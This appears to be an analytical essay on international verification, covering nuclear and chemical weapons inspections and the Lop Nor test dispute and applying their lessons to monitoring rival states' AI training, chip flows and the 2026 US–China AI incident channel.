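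The documents are better evidence of what officials feared than of what publicity would have done. In July 1970, *The New York Times* reported that American officials believed Israel had the bomb or its parts. No Arab state has acquired nuclear weapons since, though Iraq and Libya tried, so the fears might have been exaggerated. But American officials had expected some leaks. They mainly wanted to keep Israel's arsenal from becoming an established international fact, and Israel has never officially confirmed that it has one.

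Carnegie and Carson's model gives a strong reason not to hide violations. If states know that the enforcer sometimes conceals cheating, its silence no longer reassures them, and one of them may arm in response to a violation that never happened. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to break the promise when it finds a violation it cannot stop. After the Gulf War, it became apparent that the United States had concealed Iraq's programme, and Carnegie and Carson suggest that fears about such concealment may have encouraged governments to give the IAEA more power.

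An inspectorate with less discretion could reduce this suspicion, but it would also have to report violations that nobody could reverse. If inspectors announce that B has 110 launchers and will not scrap the extra ten, a third state may start building its own. The 13 cases cannot show how often this would happen with a shared verification result, because Carnegie and Carson count private briefings and authorised leaks as publicity. A joint finding might alarm other states more, since they would have less reason to doubt it, or it might help them organise pressure on B.

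### What can go wrong when inspectors use intelligence

UNSCOM is an example of an accuser using inspectors as cover. Many of its staff were on loan from governments, and it depended on those governments for intelligence. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had also used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military.

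The inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM return. Iraq had often used accusations of spying as an excuse to block legitimate inspections, but later reports of spying made the accusations much harder to dismiss. The UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. That rule protects the inspected state from spying, but governments receive little in return for their secrets.

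In North Korea, inspectors used intelligence to follow up a suspicion based on their own measurements. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that the country had done so several times. American satellite photographs then showed two sites near the Yongbyon reactor that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste, which could reveal how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the IAEA showed the photographs to its governing board, which called on North Korea to let inspectors into both sites.

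The photographs gave the board members common evidence and persuaded them, but sharing the images meant revealing some of the United States' satellite capabilities to other governments. North Korea refused the inspection, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was acting on intelligence from an enemy. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years, but inspectors did not get the access they had asked for, which the photographs could not replace.

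The case against Iran relied more heavily on documents. From 2005 the IAEA investigated a collection of papers, known as the alleged studies, that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead. In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency and a critic of the case against Iran, writes that Iran was never allowed to see all of this material. He suggests some of it might have been forged, though he admits there is no proof. He also quotes two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who say the agency had no established process for sharing such intelligence with the accused state or the governing board.

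Governments sometimes make evidence harder to authenticate by altering it before they share it. For example, Hibbs (2012) explains in *Intel Inside* that they may reduce the quality of a photograph. This can hide a satellite's capabilities, but it also removes details that would help inspectors decide whether the photograph is genuine.

Leaks created further suspicion. In November 2012 the Associated Press (AP) published a graph that appeared to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion's power. The AP said officials from a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked it to strengthen the case against Iran. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and debated whether it was genuine.

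Russian diplomats had begun to describe the agency's methods as "intelligence-driven", and Iran used the same phrase to accuse Western countries of spying on weaker ones. In 2014 Russia's representative said the agency should disclose the origin of any outside information it used and defend that information before the board. Both governments had an interest in discrediting the investigation, but a state accused with papers it cannot fully examine has a fair complaint.

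Rauf and Kelley recommend a procedure like those in the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties. The accuser would present its evidence to a council of member states, and the accused could answer before the council decided whether to hold an inspection. This would be fairer, but it would bring back the disclosure dilemma, because governments with vulnerable sources might not accuse anyone.

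Inspectors can avoid much of this conflict by using intelligence only as a tip, as Blix did in Iraq. In 2018 Israel publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA took samples there the next year and found traces of processed uranium, so it could ask Iran to explain evidence the agency had collected itself. The alleged studies were harder to test this way because they mostly described work from years earlier that might have left nothing for inspectors to find. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. But the agency relied partly on the disputed intelligence, so governments that distrusted it still had a reason to doubt the conclusion.

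## When shared results do not settle the matter

The fifth premise of the parity argument is that shared findings lead to action. But every government can receive the same finding and still take no joint action. The data may be inconclusive, the governments may disagree about how much proof is enough, or they may know that somebody cheated and do nothing about it.

### Two small tremors near Lop Nor

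On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the US under secretary of state for arms control accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had voiced concerns about China's old test site at Lop Nor since 2019 but had never directly accused China of violating the test-ban treaty. The under secretary said China had disguised the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves, a technique called decoupling.

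Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. He added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

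On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that one of the network's own stations, in Kazakhstan, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT, about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, a Reuters report, Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Floyd (2026) confirmed the same day that the network had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level, so these data alone could not show with confidence what had caused them.

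China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. Each government therefore had a motive for its position regardless of what had happened at Lop Nor.

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, also found the 09:18 signal. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake makes rock slide and usually produces stronger shear waves. The compressional waves were strong here, as Liang explains, but small earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. The following week, Yeaw himself called the event a "probable explosion", according to Newsday.

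If it was an explosion, the estimate of its size depends on how well China muffled it. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) reports an American estimate that the signal matched 10 tonnes of TNT. If China muffled the explosion, a technique called decoupling, the true figure would be much larger. The table applies the reduction factors that Liang cites from a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences.

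| Where the device exploded | Reduction in apparent size | Explosion that would look like 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | None | 10 tonnes |
| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| In a large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 700 tonnes |

China's known underground tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock, so the middle row is probably the best guide to what decoupling could have achieved there.

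Rombach thinks the accusation should be taken seriously. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity would produce two signals a few seconds apart, and this is how he interprets the recordings. Both signals should then come from the same place, but the two locations that Floyd gave are about 60 kilometres apart. Location estimates can be badly wrong when signals are this weak, so the distance weakens Rombach's interpretation without ruling it out. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* adds that both locations were more than 100 kilometres from the former test site.

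Other researchers have looked for further evidence without settling the question. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared photographs of one group of tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that the site is large and that an underground test might leave nothing visible by satellite.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the network's data for 21–23 June. His method compares new recordings with those of 76 past events in the region, which can reveal signals too weak for the standard software. It produced 30 candidate events, and their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test. However, he did not have the exact time of the alleged explosion, and analysts had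 not yet checked the candidates, so his results do not rule out a Chinese test.

In August 2026 Rombach still judged the public evidence inconclusive. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*. The experiment may help with future signals, but it cannot add to the data recorded in 2020.

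### What the shared data achieved

The recordings limited what the two governments could plausibly argue about. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten known tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996. Even the weakest shook the ground roughly 140 times as hard as a magnitude 2.75 event, so nobody can claim that China set off a large, undisguised weapon that day. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, put the event at perhaps tens of tonnes if it was an ordinary explosion, and at hundreds of tonnes or even a kilotonne if China had used a cavity.

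Every signatory also had access to the same record. When the United States accused Iraq in 2003, other governments had to judge intercepts and photographs that they could not fully examine. In 2026 the United States publicly relied on data from a station that Norway could analyse for itself, and NORSAR published a more cautious reading within two days. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence. If it did, the disclosure dilemma applied to that intelligence but not to the seismic data.

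Sharing the data did not bring the governments closer to a verdict. The signal is only somewhat more likely if China tested than if it did not, so it should change a neutral state's mind only a little, as in the earlier example using Bayes' rule. States that already distrusted China or the United States could go on doing so.

More data might have helped settle the matter. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that a 2020 American report accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. An inspection would have helped more, but the test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force, and it still needs nine ratifications.

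Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would have had to start soon after the event. Inspectors look for radioactive gases that seep out of the ground after a nuclear explosion. Half of the xenon-133 decays in about five days, and half of the argon-37 in about 35. By the time the United States made its accusation, more than five years later, both gases would have been gone, although drilling might still have found longer-lived traces. The treaty also limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and a width of 50 kilometres, so a single inspection could not have covered both locations Floyd gave.

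An inconclusive result can have serious effects. Rombach points out that the American moratorium on testing lets the United States resume if another state tests, so the allegation might give Washington a legal justification for testing. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that when the monitoring body does not support an accusation, each side can use the uncertainty to harden its position. Shared data did not prevent this, but they gave other governments grounds to reject any claim that the allegation had been proved.

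### Three inspections or seven

Governments can also agree about what their instruments can detect and still disagree about whether that is enough. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy two or three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American idea, because he had heard that the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, considered two to four sufficient. Dean said the only number he had mentioned was eight to ten. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union would not go above three. That April, Khrushchev complained to a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and now looked foolish.

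To see what the numbers meant, suppose that each year seismologists detect 50 tremors (an invented figure) that could be either earthquakes or nuclear tests, that inspectors choose at random which ones to visit, and that they always recognise a test site when they reach it. The last row uses the 20 inspections a year that the United States had asked for in 1960.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
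|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% |

Seven inspections are better than three, but the table cannot show whether either is enough. A government that fears a single secret test could reject both. Another government could accept three if it thinks that a rival would need a series of tests to gain anything and that a 28 per cent risk of exposure would deter the rival. Intelligence would improve the odds of detection by showing inspectors where to look, but each government would still have to decide which risk to worry about.

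Neither side based its number on a calculation of this kind that the other accepted. Soviet leaders saw inspection as a cover for spying and said that instruments outside the country were sufficient, so they considered three inspections a political concession. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and some senators already thought seven was too few.

In the end, the United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the agreement. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. It required no inspections. The two superpowers then carried out hundreds of tests underground.

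Gallagher (1999), in *The Politics of Verification*, a history of the test-ban negotiations, argues that verification is more a political problem than a technical one. Almost everyone in these debates said they wanted effective verification, but they meant different things by it because they disagreed about the rival's intentions and about whether a ban was desirable. Supporters of a ban could accept more doubt than people who wanted to keep testing, who could demand more certainty than any system could provide.

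The later history of the test ban supports Gallagher. Seismology improved enormously between 1963 and 1999, but doubts about verifying Chinese and Russian compliance were still among the reasons the US Senate rejected the comprehensive treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. By then, the dispute was about much smaller explosions. The technical work was still useful. Better instruments reduced the largest explosion a country could hope to hide, from thousands of tonnes of TNT to hundreds, so a senator who cared only about large tests had much less reason to object.

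In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The test is sensible, but people can disagree about which violations are significant. According to the National Academy study that Liang cites, explosions below 100 tonnes can help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tonnes and a kilotonne can help improve more advanced designs. Whether the Lop Nor event would matter militarily therefore depends partly on the decoupling factor, which nobody outside China knows.

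There is even some disagreement about what the test-ban treaty prohibits. Liang writes that all the negotiating states understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Rodgers and Bermudez say the treaty lacks an agreed definition of a test and that it is hard in practice to tell what counts as one. If they are right, two governments could have perfect information about an experiment and still disagree about whether it was legal.

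### After detection

In *After Detection—What?*, Iklé (1961) asked what happens once there is good evidence of a violation. Fred Iklé was then at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and later ran the US government's arms-control agency. At the time, negotiators were concentrating on how to detect violations. Iklé pointed out that the prospect of discovery alone does not deter a government that is thinking about cheating. The government also considers how others would respond, and whether the harm from their response would outweigh the gain from the violation.

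Suppose cheating is worth 5 to state B, and B would lose 10 if other states punished it. With an 80 per cent chance of detection and certain punishment, B expects to lose 8, so it complies. If the other states punish only one proven violation in four, the expected loss falls to 2 and B cheats. Perfect detection would raise that loss only to 2.5, so the other states would deter B much more effectively by punishing violations more reliably than by buying better sensors.

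Iklé doubted that governments would respond reliably to violations. The injured state might have to rearm at great expense, risk a war or persuade reluctant allies, and world opinion alone was unlikely to hurt the violator much. Germany's rearmament before the Second World War supports his doubt. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and would introduce conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Other governments did not need inspectors to establish these facts, because Germany had announced them itself. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than Versailles allowed.

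Syria is a more recent test that involved a formal procedure for producing shared findings. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The UN Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria broke its commitments. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

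Attacks continued, many with chlorine. In 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, set up a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. In 2016 the team concluded, in verification results shared with the whole Council, that the Syrian government had carried out three chlorine attacks and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas.

The Council did not act on them. On 28 February 2017, nine members voted for sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Five weeks later, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The joint team found the Syrian government responsible for that attack too, and Russia then blocked the renewal of the team's mandate. This sequence is what one would expect from Iklé's argument, although it does not prove that sanctions would have prevented the attack.

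Russia defended its ally by saying that the team's methods were poor and complaining that investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. They had not gone because the team had judged a visit too dangerous, and many governments found the evidence convincing without one. A refusal to act is hard to distinguish from a dispute about proof, because a government that does not want to punish an ally can always ask for more evidence.

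Some governments also took military action based on their own and their allies' intelligence, without waiting for a shared finding. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the joint team reported. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France struck Syria after an attack in Douma, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. The OPCW did not attribute the Douma attack to Syria's air force until January 2023.

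### What findings can still do without the Security Council

Iklé's critics can reply that a finding may support other consequences when the Security Council is deadlocked. In January 2017 the United States imposed sanctions on 18 Syrian officials and cited the joint team's conclusions. In 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The OPCW's new investigators reported in April 2020 that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

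A year after that report, the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organisation. They had never done this to any country before. Such decisions need a two-thirds majority and no member has a veto, so Russia could not block the suspension on its own. In November 2023 the members also recommended that governments restrict exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria.

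Evidence can also support prosecutions much later. In November 2023, French judges issued an arrest warrant for President Bashar al-Assad over the 2013 attacks. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was still head of state when the judges issued it. Rebels had overthrown him before the ruling, so the judges could issue a new warrant, but he lives in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over. The new Syrian authorities have let OPCW inspectors visit sites that the old government had concealed.

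These consequences are real, but they came too late to protect the people of Khan Shaykhun or Douma. The suspension came four years after the Ltamenah attacks, and Assad could do without a vote in The Hague while he was fighting for survival. A slow penalty may deter a government that depends on foreign trade and expects to stay in power for decades, but it is much less likely to deter one that thinks it will lose a war unless it breaks the rules.

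### What to agree beforehand

The rules are easiest to agree on before the first accusation, because governments do not yet know whom the rules will hurt. The parties need to settle at least the detection threshold, who will judge the evidence and what will happen after a violation.

A threshold should match what the instruments can detect, or the parties should accept openly that they cannot prove small violations. The test-ban treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including those far smaller than its network can reliably detect. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under transparent monitoring. That would make violations easier to prove but would also legalise tests that can help improve weapons. Limits on AI training would involve a similar choice.

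The parties also need to agree on how to convert a measurement into a judgement. In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotonnes. American officials later accused Moscow of exceeding the limit, partly because they used a formula based on Nevada, which overestimated Soviet explosions because the rock at the main Soviet site transmits shock waves better. In 1988 scientists from both countries measured explosions together at each other's test sites, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

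Existing treaties differ on who judges the evidence. The test-ban treaty leaves each state to judge for itself. The chemical weapons treaty had no standing body to name the attackers in Syria until 2018, by which time governments already knew which side the answer was likely to embarrass. A judge chosen in advance can still be wrong or biased, but governments find it harder to claim that somebody picked the judge to suit the case.

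The consequences of a violation are the hardest part to agree on. Automatic penalties deter cheating better than penalties decided case by case, but they should be mild or reversible unless the evidence is very strong, because alarms can be false. By contrast, the 2013 Security Council resolution on Syria's chemical weapons provided for measures if Syria violated it but left the Council to vote on them later, so Russia kept its veto.

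Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party complained of serious violations, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could no longer protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the UN had restored the sanctions by the end of September. Russia and China said that the three countries had no right to use the procedure and refused to recognise the result, and the procedure could not make them apply the sanctions.

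## What governments can learn about each other's AI work today

Governments learn about each other's AI work from secret intelligence and public sources. No international agreement yet caps AI training, so there are no inspectors to report on it. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Intelligence agencies and outside researchers can find many of the largest data centres, but they have much more trouble telling what the computers inside are doing or how capable an unreleased model is.

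### What national technical means can show

Developers train the largest AI models in buildings that are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the halls under construction, the substation that supplies their electricity and the cooling equipment on or beside them. Infrared images can show whether a finished site is running. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system gives a rough limit on how many chips the site can hold.

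Suppose state A's analysts conclude that one of B's sites can draw 240 megawatts. Chips like Nvidia's H100 need roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and cooling, so the site could hold about 170,000 of them. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would perform

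170,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A now knows that B could carry out a training run of that size, but not whether B did. The site would look much the same from above if B had spent those 100 days using it to answer questions for millions of customers.

Agencies can also track chips through customs records, company accounts and informants, but chips become harder to trace after the first sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries too, so a count of the chips inside China would miss some of their computing power. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such remote access on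 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Sales figures are ambiguous too. Four days after the new rules, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence. He linked this to China's effort to build its own chips, an effort he thought was probably many years behind. But few orders could also mean that Chinese developers were getting enough chips elsewhere.

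Even a perfect count of B's chips would leave A unsure how capable B's newest model is. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if B's secret methods are 16 months ahead of what A assumes, B gets as much from its chips as A would expect from four times as many. An informant in B's laboratory might reveal this, but A would then face the disclosure dilemma.

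### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, would make peace between AI powers depend on this kind of intelligence. They reason that if only one state had AI far more capable than people, it could dominate all the others, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

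Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading AI powers are already in a position they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to race ahead, its rivals might start by spying and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could use cyberattacks against the data centre or its power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre. If every state expects this response, none should try to race ahead.

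In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss. Here it has to strike before the rival succeeds, while the evidence is still uncertain. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that B is close to a decisive breakthrough. A's intelligence service raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases in which B really is close, and in 20 per cent of cases in which it is not. After an alarm, the chance that B is close is

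(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31.

If A attacks whenever it gets an alarm, about seven in ten of its attacks will hit a project that posed no such threat. If it waits for better evidence, it may act too late. The errors also weaken deterrence, because B faces a 20 per cent risk of attack even if it holds back.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably observe how close a rival is to the breakthrough they fear. There may be little to see, as with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model surprised many Western observers in January 2025. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 chips in about eight weeks. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would have drawn about 3 megawatts, too little to make a data centre stand out from the air.

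Outsiders could not check DeepSeek's figure or Wang's claim that month that the company had about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred it from buying. Both could be true, since a company can own many more chips than it uses in one training run.

Replying to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that agencies could learn a great deal by hacking developers and recruiting their staff, and that deterrence does not need perfect information. They are probably right that a very large project would leak. But A's decision to attack would depend on how close B is to success, and spies might learn only that B is using AI to speed up its research. If developers improved their security, as their own governments would want, rivals would see less and might attack on weaker evidence.

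### Accusations that Chinese developers copied American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. Developers often do this with their own models, but the leading American companies forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones.

In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic, in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, accused three Chinese companies of using the outputs of its Claude models to train their own. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

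The US government made a broader accusation in April. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told federal agencies in a memorandum that organisations based mainly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Chinese officials called the charge baseless and said China protects intellectual property.

Anthropic's logs may show who sent its models which requests, but any training on the answers took place on the Chinese companies' computers. Each side therefore holds only part of the evidence, and a neutral government cannot examine any of it. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with these companies and argued that its findings strengthened the case for limiting chip exports to China. It could publish more of its logs, but they might expose other customers' data and show the accused companies how it identified them.

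DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on answers from OpenAI's systems, though some of the web pages it collected contained them. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, said he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used such answers to train R1. He thought it probably had not needed to, because other laboratories' experiments suggested that its published method worked without them. Outsiders could check those experiments, but the results could show only that DeepSeek's account was plausible.

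### Counting data centres in public

Some of what intelligence agencies see is also public. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, publishes estimates of the size and growth of large AI data centres, based on several kinds of evidence.

1. They find sites through company announcements, news reports and planning records.
2. They look for permits. An application to run backup generators, for example, may list how many there are and how much power each can supply.
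3. They examine satellite images taken over several months to see when roofs, substations and cooling units appear.
4. They count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power it can use.
5. They convert the power into a number of chips, using what the owner has disclosed about the models it buys.

Comparing permits with images can correct errors that come from relying on either alone. A permit may describe a building that the company never finishes, and an image may show a finished hall that has no electricity yet.

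A foreign ministry with no satellites can read the same public estimates from Epoch as the CIA, examine the method and look for mistakes. This provides substantial parity for very little money, but the parity is uneven. When Epoch launched the project in November 2025, it concentrated on the United States, where companies announce their plans and local authorities publish permits. The sites it covered held about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Chinese records are harder to obtain, so public tracking reveals more about the United States than about China.

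The United States and China also haven't agreed in advance to accept Epoch's figures, whereas OPEC's members did agree to accept those of their outside estimators. If Epoch reported that a Chinese site exceeded some limit, Beijing could dismiss the estimate as the work of an American organisation.

Governments can learn more from testing each other's released models than from observing each other's data centres. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with enough chips can run and test the models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse than leading American ones and were easier to manipulate. The centre was an interested party, but a laboratory in Beijing or Geneva could download the same models and repeat the tests. Outsiders cannot examine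 the strongest American models as closely, because their developers keep the weights secret. They also cannot test models that a company is still using only internally.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out chip export controls. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency", according to the American security magazine War on the Rocks (2026).

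Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two countries would hold their next exchange by November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China confirmed the channel and the November date in a one-page statement, which *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) called "light on details".

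China's Commerce Ministry counted the New York talks as the first AI dialogue between China and the US and said they took place under the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). So economic officials have led the work on both sides, but an incident channel would need people who can quickly interpret a technical report.

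Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. This would be useful, but Chinese officials could learn how Americans test a model for dangerous abilities without learning what the tests found.

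He and Bessent planned to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Their earlier talks had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official account promised greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

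Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch any major military operation without human involvement. The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so this would extend the principle to other forces. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. Compliance would be hard to monitor, because a state that observes a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a computer ordered it.

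The governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place.

### Why notification is not verification

War on the Rocks classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary and non-binding steps to make rivals less opaque and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union developed such measures after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some of these measures later included ways to check what states reported.

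| Measure | What states tell each other | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Messages in a crisis | Nobody, under the agreement |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Military exercises of more than 25,000 troops, at least 21 days ahead | Observers, if the host chooses to invite them |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Exercises of at least 13,000 troops, at least 42 days ahead | Observers at exercises of 17,000 or more, and inspectors whom the host cannot refuse |
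| US–China AI channel, 2026 | AI incidents | Nobody, as announced |

Messages can be useful even when they are unverified. The United States used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading its actions. Both governments wanted to avoid a war, so each had some reason to believe the other. An AI channel could similarly help if an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital's computers and Washington wanted to explain before Beijing retaliated.

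The Stockholm Document gave states a way to check each other's statements, which the hotline did not. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk to see whether it matched the Soviet notification. A later agreement, the Vienna Document, required states to invite observers to most exercises of 13,000 troops or more. Russia and Belarus announced that their Zapad exercise of 2017 would involve 12,700, but many Western officials thought the true number was several times higher. A duty to report large AI training runs would create the same temptation to declare a run just below the threshold, or to split it into smaller ones.

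States can also stop reporting, as Russia did in 2023 when it announced it would no longer share information about its forces under the Vienna Document. Communication channels also fail if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon it said was spying.

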